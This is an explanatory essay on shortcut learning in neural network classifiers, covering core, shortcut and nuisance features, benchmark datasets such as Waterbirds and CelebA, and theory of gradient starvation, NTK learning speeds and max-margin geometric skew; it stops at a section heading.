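# How shortcut features crowd out core features in neural network training

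## What shortcut, core and nuisance features are

Shortcut learning is a common failure of neural networks. A network trained to classify inputs can learn to rely on a property that happens to agree with the right answer in the training data, and it then makes mistakes on inputs where the two no longer agree. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gave the usual illustration as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most photographs of camels show deserts. A network trained on such photographs can get nearly all of them right by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

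Real software does something close to this. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a few cow pictures through a commercial image tagger. It gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 on an alpine pasture, but left "cow" out of its top five labels for two beach scenes. The paper's main experiment is stronger evidence than these few pictures. A classifier trained on wildlife photographs from ten fixed cameras had an error of 19% on new pictures from the same places and 41% on pictures from places it had not trained on. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at the new places. The scenery around the animal therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since lighting and camera type also differ between sites.

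In the cow and camel case, the animal's shape is a *core feature* because it determines the label in training and in every setting where people intend to use the model. The landscape is a *shortcut feature* because it agrees with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, and a network learns it easily. A *nuisance feature* is any property that does not determine the label. This includes the landscape, as well as the brightness of the sky, the make of the camera and dust on the lens, most of which are unrelated to the label. Many papers call a shortcut a "spurious feature". Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, describe the two words as largely synonymous, though "spurious" more often suggests a badly constructed dataset and "shortcut" a feature that models easily come to rely on.

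Whether a feature is core depends on the task, not on the pixels alone. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the animal the spurious one. It also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as cows standing on grass more often than on sand, from those created by how the data was collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one class. Collecting more pictures in the same way does not remove either kind of correlation.

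### Training and testing a classifier

A two-class classifier turns an input x into one number, its *output score* s(x), also known as a logit. A positive score means "cow", a negative one "camel", and a standard formula converts the score into a probability. The *cross-entropy loss* on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95 and about 3.0 when it is 0.05, so a confident mistake produces nearly sixty times the loss of an equally confident correct prediction.

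*Gradient descent* reduces the average loss in small steps. At each step, the training program computes how a slight increase in each of the network's weights would change the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Ordinary training, which researchers call "empirical risk minimization" (ERM), is this procedure with no correction for shortcuts.

The network computes the score from the input through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list. Each list is an *internal representation* of the input. The last layer before the output produces the representation h(x). The score is a weighted sum of the entries of h(x) plus a constant b, so s(x) = w · h(x) + b.

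Nothing in this procedure fixes how the network gets the labels right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit such data: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location. It did well on new pictures with the same placement and fell to guessing when the placement changed. (A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have taken this particular shortcut, so what counts as easy depends partly on the architecture.)

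*In-distribution* testing uses new examples from the same distribution as the training data, and it cannot distinguish those three rules. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) testing uses examples from a different distribution, such as stars in the moons' corners or cows on beaches. Researchers also group the test examples by each combination of label and shortcut value, and report the lowest accuracy of any group. This *worst-group accuracy* can reveal a shortcut even when average accuracy is high.

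### A running example

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 examples, half are cows and half are camels. The core feature indicates the correct label in every example. The shortcut indicates the correct label in 950, so its *agreement rate* is p = 0.95. Those 950 are the *majority examples*, and the 50 in which the shortcut indicates the wrong label are the *minority examples*.

In symbols, the label y is +1 or −1, and the input has two parts, x = (x_core, x_short). The core part x_core always equals y, while the shortcut part x_short equals y with probability p and −y with probability 1 − p. Up to a scaling constant, this is the four-point dataset that Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use as an abstract version of the cows and camels example. Their general definition uses the classifier with the smallest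 worst-case error across all the distributions the model might face at test time. The core features, which they call "invariant", are the ones that affect this classifier's output.

A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores as follows:

| Test data | Shortcut only | Core only |
|---|---|---|
| Same agreement as in training (p = 0.95) | 95% | 100% |
| Shortcut unrelated to the label (p = 0.5) | 50% | 100% |
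| Agreement reversed (p = 0.05) | 5% | 100% |

Its worst-group accuracy is 0% in every row, because it gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong.

Relying on the shortcut does not give a lower training loss here either. A shortcut-only classifier does best by giving its answer a probability of 0.95 each time, for an average loss of about 0.20, and three quarters of that comes from the 50 minority examples. A core-only classifier can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Nagarajan and colleagues stress that this makes the failure much harder to explain than in many earlier theoretical examples, where the core feature was only partly informative, so any classifier that maximized accuracy had to use the shortcut as well. Part of the explanation is that a network tends to learn the core feature more slowly when an easy shortcut is present.

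The network can also reach 100% training accuracy without the core feature. It can use the shortcut for the 950 pictures and fit each of the other 50 by a detail that sets it apart, such as a twig or a patch of glare.

### Four image datasets

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built *Waterbirds* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds. It has 4,795 training images, with 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background, which leaves 56 waterbirds on land. Ordinary training fitted every training image, including the minority with mismatched backgrounds, and reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group. Much of what the network used to fit the minority examples failed to carry over to new ones, though we cannot tell from the accuracies alone what it used.

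The same paper uses *CelebA*, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair color as the label and gender as the shortcut. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average but only 41.1% on the worst group.

*Colored MNIST*, from Arjovsky and colleagues, consists of handwritten digits in red or green, labeled by whether the digit is below five, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Color agrees with the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. This dataset differs from the running example in that the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. Color is therefore the better predictor in training, and a network that relies on it has solved the training problem.

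*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced *domino* images, which stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a small photograph of a car or a truck. In the original set, both halves always match the label. Later versions make the digit less reliable. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) compares digits that match the label 100%, 99% and 95% of the time, and *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) uses 95%. The running image example uses dominoes in which the photograph always matches the label and the digit matches it 95% of the time.

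### The nuisance feature space

Now take two pictures of the same cow, one on grass and one on sand. The core features are equal, so any difference between the representations, d = h(x′) − h(x), is a response to the landscape. Do the same for every nuisance property, and the directions of all these differences together span the network's *nuisance feature space*. One can define it for the weights too, as the set of weight directions that respond to nuisance features. This is a working definition and not an established one, since papers measure the thing in different ways or measure only parts of it. (Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Modeling in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use "nuisance space" for something else, the set of values that a nuisance variable can take.)

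The space can hold shortcuts, such as grass; background properties that are independent of the label, such as brightness; and accidental details of single examples, such as the twig that identifies one particular cow on sand. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) build the first two into an artificial dataset of strings of +1s and −1s. Some positions in each string determine the label, some form a shortcut, and the rest are irrelevant.

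A network that learns grass as a shortcut has, by definition, at least one nuisance direction. Researchers don't yet know whether learning grass also makes the network respond to more properties like brightness and more accidental details like the twig, or whether those responses have other causes, such as too few examples or the random initial weights. Answering this question requires distinguishing three quantities that researchers often treat as one.

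*Decodability* is how well a simple classifier trained on the network's representation can predict a feature. Qiu and colleagues measure it by retraining only the network's last layer to predict that feature, using data where the shortcut and the label are unrelated.

*Reliance* is how much the network's actual output changes with the feature. Shah and colleagues test it by replacing one feature's value in each example with a random draw, so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Accuracy drops to 50% if the network depended on that feature alone, and stays the same if the network ignored it. Cruder interventions can mislead. Several domino studies black out the digit to see what the network has learned from the photograph, but *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* points out that a network may still respond to the blacked-out half. Because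 a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, the network can treat a black rectangle as weak evidence for a 1.

The last quantity is the *number of directions*. Neither decodability nor reliance determines it, because the same landscape information could sit in one direction or be spread over forty with both unchanged. Decodability doesn't determine reliance either. By the algebra above, a change of landscape changes the score by w · d, which is zero if the output weights w are perpendicular to d, however easily a decoder could read the landscape off h(x). Finer measurements do not necessarily give the number of directions. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shallow layers contribute mostly to encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly to losing the core one, but it does not count nuisance directions.

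### Where the term comes from

The idea is older than neural networks. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language, until investigators found that it was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that appeared to distinguish colors in a maze, which was surprising given their eyesight, but were actually smelling the paint. Psychologists call this "unintended cue learning". Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the horse's name to machine learning, where researchers already studied related problems under names such as "dataset bias" and "covariate shift". In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped these ideas under the term "shortcut learning". They defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail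 under more challenging test conditions.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, write that the field "still lacks a unified, formal definition of shortcut features". They sort earlier work into three complementary lines, which define a shortcut as a feature that fails when the distribution changes, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. In all three, they observe, a shortcut is easy to learn but is no basis for solving the actual task. Under their own definition, roughly, feature A is a shortcut relative to feature B if the classifier's mistakes on pairs of inputs follow A more than B. They prove that, given a core feature, any classifier with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has a shortcut in this sense. This is not very surprising, since the classifier's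 own output, treated as a feature, will usually qualify. But a definition this broad is a poor fit for the question of what enlarges the nuisance feature space, because a memorized twig could count as a shortcut too.

Other recent definitions are narrower. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow language instructions, defines shortcut learning as reliance on an irrelevant visual cue in place of the instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026), a feature is spurious only if, during training, it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks. The core feature in the running example already determines every label, so the grass would not be spurious by that definition.

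## Theory of training: why the easier feature is learned first and slows the harder one

In the running example, a network that used only the animal would reach a lower training loss than one that used only the landscape. Theorists explain why networks use the landscape anyway by looking at how training proceeds. Gradient descent fits easily extracted features sooner, and fitting each feature reduces the gradient for learning the rest.

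### Learning speed in very wide networks

A training step that raises the score on one picture also changes the scores on others. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced a way to compute the size of that change. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel value K(x, x′) is the sum, over all weights, of the sensitivity of s(x) to a weight times the sensitivity of s(x′) to the same weight. Two pictures of cows on grass will usually have a large kernel value, so a step that raises the score on one also raises the score on the other. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training, and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters.

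This makes the speed of learning easy to calculate for the squared loss, ½(y − s(x))². Let r be the list of errors y − s(x), one per training example. With learning rate η, these errors change at the rate −ηKr. Multiplying an eigenvector of K by K only rescales it by a number κ, its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the training set, such as "positive on the grass pictures, negative on the sand pictures". After t steps, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ has been multiplied by exp(−ηκt), so training fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

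Jacot and colleagues compared this prediction with real networks on a batch of 512 handwritten digits. As they made the network wider, its path along one of these directions approached the predicted exponential. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), Cao, Fang and colleagues proved that finite-width networks also learn the large-eigenvalue directions first, if they are wide enough and have enough data. In their result, the small-eigenvalue directions take longer and require more examples and wider networks.

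The running example has two such directions. Let the model be linear, s = w_core·x_core + w_short·x_short, and let the landscape take the values ±3 while the animal takes ±1, so that the landscape is easier to extract. With p = 0.95 and the loss averaged over the training set, the eigenvalues are about 9.83 and 0.17. The fast direction is mostly landscape with a little animal mixed in. The slow one is mostly animal, with some landscape subtracted. For η = 0.01 the formula gives:

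| Steps | Error left, fast direction | Error left, slow direction | Score, cow on grass | Score, cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 98% | 0.58 | −0.44 |
| 50 | 1% | 92% | 0.92 | −0.60 |
| 300 | 0% | 59% | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 18% | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 2,500 | 0% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The target score for a cow is 1. After 50 steps, the model's score is nearly right for cows on grass but clearly negative for cows on sand, and it takes more than 300 steps to turn positive for cows on sand. The landscape feature also slows the learning of the animal feature. If the two were unrelated (p = 0.5), the animal would have its own direction with κ = 1, and its weight would reach 0.95 after 300 steps. With p = 0.95, the weight is only 0.46 after the same number of steps. Each eigenvector contains some of both features, so the features affect each other's learning even though the eigenvectors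 don't interact.

### Which features get large eigenvalues

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) derives the general case for linear networks. It models the data as clusters, such as a large cluster of cows on grass and a much smaller one of cows on sand. Cluster k has center μ_k and contains a share π_k of the data. Each eigenvalue is the average variance within the clusters plus an eigenvalue of the matrix Σ π_k μ_k μ_kᵀ. (The table above is the special case with no variance within clusters.) Directions that point toward large clusters, or toward clusters far from the origin, therefore have large eigenvalues. If cows on sand look much like camels on sand, the direction that separates them has a small eigenvalue.

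For real images, Lim and colleagues computed how well a set of labels lines up with the top eigenvectors of the network's actual kernel, and called this "availability". On Waterbirds and CelebA, with a pretrained 18-layer image network, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. This isn't very surprising, because the researchers had found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own test predictions. Their test on handwritten digits with an artificial patch in the corner is cleaner, because they set the strength of the shortcut themselves. Availability rose as they enlarged the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels.

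Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show that the shortcut leads at the start of training if β_s(2p − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. With p = 0.95, the shortcut has to be more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. They prove, again in the NTK setting, that when this condition holds, there is an initial period in which the expected loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on majority examples and above it on minority examples, where ln 2 is the loss from giving both classes equal probability. The network therefore gets worse on minority examples before it improves on them.

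They also trained a 50-layer network on Waterbirds and recorded its average scores for landbirds on land, using the whole picture, the background alone and the bird alone. The background score settled much sooner than the bird score. This matches the theorem, although cutting a bird out of its picture produces an image unlike any in the training set.

### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, under which learning speeds change during training. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the curvature of the loss as weighting the kernel. If the network gives the correct label probability q, this curvature is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when the network is undecided (q = 0.5) and 0.0475 when q = 0.95. Training therefore slows down along directions that depend on examples the network already classifies confidently.

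The gradient pushes an example's score in the right direction with a force of 1 − q, which we can call the example's *gradient weight*. This weight is 0.5 at q = 0.5, 0.05 at q = 0.95 and 0.001 at q = 0.999. It is the same whichever feature made the network confident, so once grass has raised q to 0.999 for a picture of a cow, that picture contributes almost nothing to learning the cow's shape.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect *gradient starvation*. Their theorem is about a common feature and a rare one that are equally trustworthy. Suppose every cow picture shows the animal's face, a share r of them also shows a cowbell, and camels never have either. Training stops once the network gives every cow picture a probability of at least 1 − δ. The theorem says that a picture containing only the bell then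 gets a probability of at most

1 / (1 + exp(−r · ln((1 − δ)/δ))).

The proof compares how fast the two responses grow. Only a share r of the pictures updates the network's response to the bell, and in those pictures the face has already raised the score and so reduced the gradient. The bell's contribution to the score therefore never exceeds r times that of the face. If r = 0.1 and the face alone gives a probability of 99.99%, the face contributes 9.2 to the score and the bell at most 0.92, so the bell alone gives a probability of at most 72%. For r = 0.01, the bell alone gives at most 52%, barely better than guessing.

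Most of this bound comes from the bell's rarity, since the bell would receive only a tenth of the updates even without starvation. Starvation makes it very hard for the bell to catch up. For the bell alone to reach 95%, the network's odds on the face alone must reach at least 19¹⁰, or about six trillion to one. The theorem also assumes a network with one hidden layer, classes that a straight boundary can separate, and starting weights that already respond to the two classes through different neurons.

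Tachet des Combes and colleagues then brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a standard dataset. A network trained on the altered pictures scored 100% on altered test pictures and 43.2% on the original ones. They conclude that the network had not learned the features that distinguish cats from dogs. The result does show that the network relied completely on brightness, but the other features may still have been decodable from its internal representation. The experiment also had no minority examples, so once the network had fitted brightness, no picture still had a large gradient.

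### A definition and a theorem

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition that concerns the end of training, not its speed. They take the table of sensitivities of every training score to every weight, multiply each row by its label, and split the table into perpendicular directions by singular value decomposition. They call each direction a feature. Its strength is the singular value s_j, whose square is an eigenvalue of the kernel, and the network's response z_j is the part of its output that lies along it. With z_j* as the response at the training optimum, feature i starves feature j if

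dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0.

In words, if feature i were stronger, the fully trained network would respond more weakly to feature j. These features are patterns over the whole training set, so "grass" or "the shape of a cow" may not match any single one of them.

The theorem covers two-class problems with the cross-entropy loss and a network wide enough for the NTK approximation to hold. It assumes *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Without a penalty, larger scores always lower the cross-entropy loss on separable data, so the loss has no finite optimum and z_j* would not exist. The theorem also assumes two features that overlap slightly. Each belongs mainly to one example or block of examples, and a small number δ > 0 measures how much the first feature also helps with the second example. Under these conditions, the first feature starves the second if s₁² > s₂².

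The proof assumes weak decay and keeps only the terms proportional to δ. Pezeshki and colleagues also ran a two-example case with a coupling of 0.6, which is not small. As they raised the first feature's strength, s₁, from 2 to 6 with s₂ fixed at 2, the response to the second feature fell.

If the first feature counted against the second example, the coupling δ would be negative, the formula would change sign, and the response to the weaker feature would grow. The running example contains both cases, since grass helps the network with the 950 majority pictures and misleads it on the 50 minority ones. The majority pictures therefore slow the learning of the core feature, while the minority pictures continue to train the network to use it.

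Pezeshki and colleagues show that a small change in the data can trigger starvation. They trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large output scores, which they call spectral decoupling, did.

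### Parity functions as features of controlled difficulty

In the NTK results, "easy" means a large eigenvalue, which depends on the network as well as the data. Qiu and colleagues wanted features whose difficulty they could set in advance. In their strings of +1s and −1s, a feature can be a *parity*, the product of a fixed group of entries. A parity of two entries is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ. Someone who knows all but one of the entries still can't predict the product. The difficulty of learning a parity with gradient-based training rises exponentially with the number of entries. The core feature is a parity of c entries, and the shortcut is a parity of s other entries, with s smaller than c.

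Their first result compares the gradients before the first step. Consider a hidden neuron whose weights all start at +1. It is active when the string has more +1s than −1s, so its activity is a majority vote. A majority vote of n entries is slightly correlated with the product of any k of them, for odd k, and this correlation ξ_k shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2). The gradient on an entry of the shortcut depends on the product of the other s − 1 entries, and the gradient on a core entry depends on the product of the other c − 1. Compared with an irrelevant entry, the extra push at the start has the size

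- (p − ½)(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1}) for an entry of the shortcut,
- ½(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1}) for an entry of the core feature.

If the strings have 101 entries, the shortcut uses two, the core feature uses four and p = 0.95, the extra push on the shortcut entries is about 87 times that on the core entries. Each additional pair of entries in the core feature multiplies this ratio by roughly n.

In the full formula, the irrelevant entries also receive a small gradient. In the same example, the shortcut makes this gradient about 28 times as large as it would be at p = 0.5, although it is still only 1% of the gradient on the shortcut entries. The gradient on this neuron's core entries starts at about 32 times that on the irrelevant ones without the shortcut, but only about twice as large with it. So a shortcut does move the network's weights on irrelevant inputs at the first step. The calculation covers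 only one kind of neuron at that step and doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

### The slowdown factor 4p(1 − p)

Qiu and colleagues next suppose that the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible and nothing else. The best such classifier assigns probability p to each of its answers, so its score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), with the sign that the shortcut indicates. For p = 0.95, the log-odds are ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

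In the running example, every picture starts with a probability of 0.5 and so a gradient weight of 0.5. Once the network has learned the shortcut, each majority picture has a weight of 0.05 and each minority picture a weight of 0.95:

| | 950 majority pictures | 50 minority pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Shortcut learned | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |

The core feature predicts the correct label in every picture, so its gradient is proportional to the total weight, which has fallen to 95/500 = 0.19 of its initial size. For any p, the majority and the minority each contribute a weight of p(1 − p) per training example. Their combined weight is 2p(1 − p), compared with ½ at the start, so the ratio is 4p(1 − p).

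The shortcut predicts the correct label in the majority pictures and the wrong one in the minority pictures, so its gradient is proportional to the difference between the two columns. It starts at 450, slightly less than the 500 for the core feature, so the network learns the shortcut first only because the shortcut is easier to extract. Once the network has learned it, the two columns are equal, the gradient is zero, and the shortcut stops growing.

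| Agreement rate p | Score of the best shortcut-only classifier | Core gradient, as a fraction of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 |

A shortcut that is right 60% of the time barely slows learning of the core feature, while one that is right 99% of the time slows it about 25-fold. This fits the results of Qiu and colleagues, who trained small networks on parities and found that the time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed with p until p passed a threshold, then rose steeply. They suggest another reason for the threshold, which is that the shortcut has the larger gradient at the start only when p is high enough.

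The slowdown also eases late in training, as the network learns the core feature. Qiu and colleagues find this by computing the best shortcut response for each level of confidence in the core feature. In the limit of high confidence, their formula gives 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.44 for p = 0.95.

Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with the squared loss are more robust because they lack gradient starvation. However, the initial slowdown is the same for both losses. With the squared loss, the best shortcut-only score in the running example is 2p − 1 = 0.9. That leaves an error of 0.1 on each majority picture and 1.9 on each minority picture. The total is 95 + 95 = 190, which is again 0.19 of the starting total of 1,000. This is also why the animal's direction in the first table had an eigenvalue of about 0.17, when it would have been 1 without the correlation. So if the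 squared loss does help, the reason must lie later in training.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The factor 4p(1 − p) is exact under strong assumptions. Qiu and colleagues assume that the network splits into one part that has reached the best shortcut-only classifier and another whose output is still close to zero. They do not prove that ordinary training produces this split. Their proof that a network can learn the shortcut parity uses a modified procedure, which takes one gradient step on the first layer, freezes it and then trains the second. They say that proving the core and shortcut parts stay separate is particularly hard.

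*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) presents evidence that the shortcut part may not be stable. In an 18-layer network trained on Colored MNIST at a high learning rate, neurons that responded mainly to color early in training often no longer did so by the end. In a smaller network, individual large updates reset a neuron's growing use of color, presumably when the network had misclassified minority examples. The assumption that the shortcut part is stable therefore probably fits small learning rates better than large ones.

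Networks sometimes learn the shortcut and the core feature at the same time rather than in separate phases. Qiu and colleagues saw this when they tested "staircase" features, which are sums of the form x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, where each term helps the network find the next. They consider staircases closer to real data than parities, because real features also tend to build on simpler ones.

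LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give the first proof that follows ordinary training from start to finish in a network that is not linearized. The core feature is a parity of two input entries (the XOR function), and the shortcut is a single entry. The network has one hidden layer and trains on fresh random batches with the cross-entropy loss. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the sign that makes it useful. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially and dominate all the others. In the last phase, the majority examples have large scores, so the gradients shrink and the core weights stay suppressed. By the time the network would have learned the core feature without the shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to 0% on the minority.

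The proof for the last phase requires the minority share 1 − p to shrink toward zero faster than 1/ln d as the string length d grows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a fixed share, such as the 5% in the running example. For fixed shares, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature. This agrees with the results of Qiu and colleagues, whose networks eventually fit the core parity perfectly even at p = 0.99.

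For p below 1, the theory predicts that the network eventually learns the core feature, but with a delay, since 4p(1 − p) reaches zero only at p = 1. In practice, the network may still never learn it, because training may end too early or the network may first fit the finite set of minority examples in some other way. Qiu and colleagues found that when they limited the amount of data, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

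The results of Li and colleagues and of LaBonte and Muthukumar seem to conflict, but they could both be true. In the game-theoretic model of Li and colleagues, training on the full dataset at every step favors shortcuts, while the noise from small random batches favors core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut is learned first even with random batches. But their theorem requires very large batches, which contain little noise, and covers a limited stretch of training, whereas Li and colleagues describe which features dominate in the long run.

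### When starvation helps

Starvation does no harm if the dominant feature is reliable. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why large networks generalize so well: the network learns mostly from frequent features, so it ignores the peculiarities of single examples. Pezeshki and colleagues make the same conjecture, but they also illustrate the harm with a thought experiment. In a chess book, a red arrow marks the best move in every position, and a network trained on the book learns to follow the arrows. This works as long as there are arrows, but once the network has learned to follow them, training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

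Starvation bears on whether shortcuts enlarge the nuisance feature space, because on examples the network already classifies confidently, it weakens the gradient for irrelevant details as much as for the core feature. In the running example, a twig in one majority picture gets a tenth of its initial push, because that picture's gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. A twig in a minority picture gets nearly twice its initial push, because the weight there has risen to 0.95. The shortcut thus makes the network less likely to memorize details of the 950 majority pictures and more likely to memorize details of the other 50, whose share of the total gradient has risen from 5% to half. This lasts until the network learns the core feature or memorizes those 50 pictures, and the core feature takes longer to learn when p is higher.

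## Theory of the trained classifier: why it keeps relying on the shortcut

Fully trained networks still use shortcuts, even when the core feature indicates every label correctly, so training doesn't eventually make up for the core feature's slow start. Nagarajan and colleagues set out to explain why, starting from a case where the theory predicts that a trained network shouldn't use the shortcut.

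The classifier here is linear, s(x) = w_core·x_core + w_short·x_short, and is trained on the four-point dataset. The *margin* of an example is y·s(x), which is positive if the classifier is right and large if it is also confident. The *max-margin classifier* has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear classifier can fit all the training labels, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss makes the direction of its weights converge to that of the max-margin classifier. Roughly, this is because the loss on a well-fitted example shrinks like exp(−margin), so late in training the examples with the smallest margins supply nearly all of the gradient.

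For the four points, the max-margin classifier must satisfy w_core + w_short ≥ 1 (cow on grass) and w_core − w_short ≥ 1 (cow on sand). Adding these gives w_core ≥ 1, so the solution with the smallest norm is w_core = 1 and w_short = 0. The solution is the same at p = 0.95 and p = 0.999, because it depends on which points occur in the training set, not on how often they occur. So in the simplest model of cows and camels, a fully trained classifier ignores the landscape.

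Nagarajan and colleagues then looked for the least they had to add to an easy task to make the classifier fail. In their tasks, the core feature predicts every label and has the same distribution in training and at test time. The shortcut takes only two values, has its own input coordinate, and is unrelated to the core feature within each class. Each condition rules out a less interesting explanation for the failure. They found two ways a linear classifier still ends up using the shortcut, and called them *geometric skew* and *statistical skew*.

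### Geometric skew: the shortcut saves weight

In the four-point dataset, all cows are equally easy to recognize. Suppose instead that each cow, whether on sand or grass, has a 1% chance of being half hidden, which lowers its core feature from 1 to 0.25. The 950 majority pictures will almost certainly include some half-hidden cows, but there is a 60% chance that the 50 minority pictures include none.

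If the training pictures include no hidden cows on sand, a classifier that uses only the core feature needs w_core = 4 to give the hidden cows on grass a margin of 1. The max-margin classifier also uses the shortcut, which allows smaller weights. The constraints are 0.25·w_core + w_short ≥ 1 for the hidden cows on grass and w_core − w_short ≥ 1 for the ordinary cows on sand. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_core = 1.6 and w_short = 0.6, which reduce the sum of squared weights from 16 to 2.9. This classifier fits every training picture and recognizes ordinary cows on sand, but it gives a new picture of a hidden cow on sand a score of 0.25·1.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, which means "camel".

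The general argument compares two weight vectors that use only core features. Let W_all be the length of the shortest one that gives every training example a margin of 1, and W_min the length of the shortest one that does so for the minority alone. If κ = W_min/W_all is small, it is cheap to handle the majority with the shortcut and the minority with the core features. For a shortcut with values ±1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, apart from small correction terms,

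1 − 2√κ ≤ w_short ≤ 1/κ − 1.

At κ = 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut lowers a margin of 1 to −0.6 or less. As κ approaches 1, the upper bound approaches zero, and so does the classifier's reliance on the shortcut.

The argument depends on larger training sets requiring longer weight vectors. Nagarajan and colleagues treat this as an observation and suspect that it holds because larger sets contain rarer and harder examples. They confirmed the observation for max-margin classifiers trained on 50,000 random nonlinear features of handwritten digits. When they added a two-valued shortcut and reversed it at test time, accuracy fell steadily as they raised p from 0.5 to 1.

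Their clearest numbers come from a small medical dataset, where the task is to predict a person's obesity level from height, weight and habits. In the original data, whether the person used public transport was almost unrelated to the label, and a max-margin classifier labeled every test example correctly. They then selected a training set in which public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The classifier trained on this set was right for 99.5% of the test examples where the two agreed and 57.2% of those where they disagreed.

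The neural network experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with colored lines drawn through the middle of each picture. Each class had its own color pattern. Half of the training pictures carried the pattern of their own class, and the other half carried one of the other nine at random. This 50% match rate is well above the 10% expected if the patterns were unrelated to the classes. A 20-layer network lost about 10% or more of its accuracy when the patterns no longer followed the training correlation.

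The geometric explanation of this failure is only an analogy for deep networks, not a theorem, because their margins have no simple link to the length of their weights. Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. This distance grew with the number of CIFAR-10 images when they kept the learning rate fixed. It leveled off when they used a decaying learning rate, which they attributed to the decay itself.

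### Failures from features unrelated to the label

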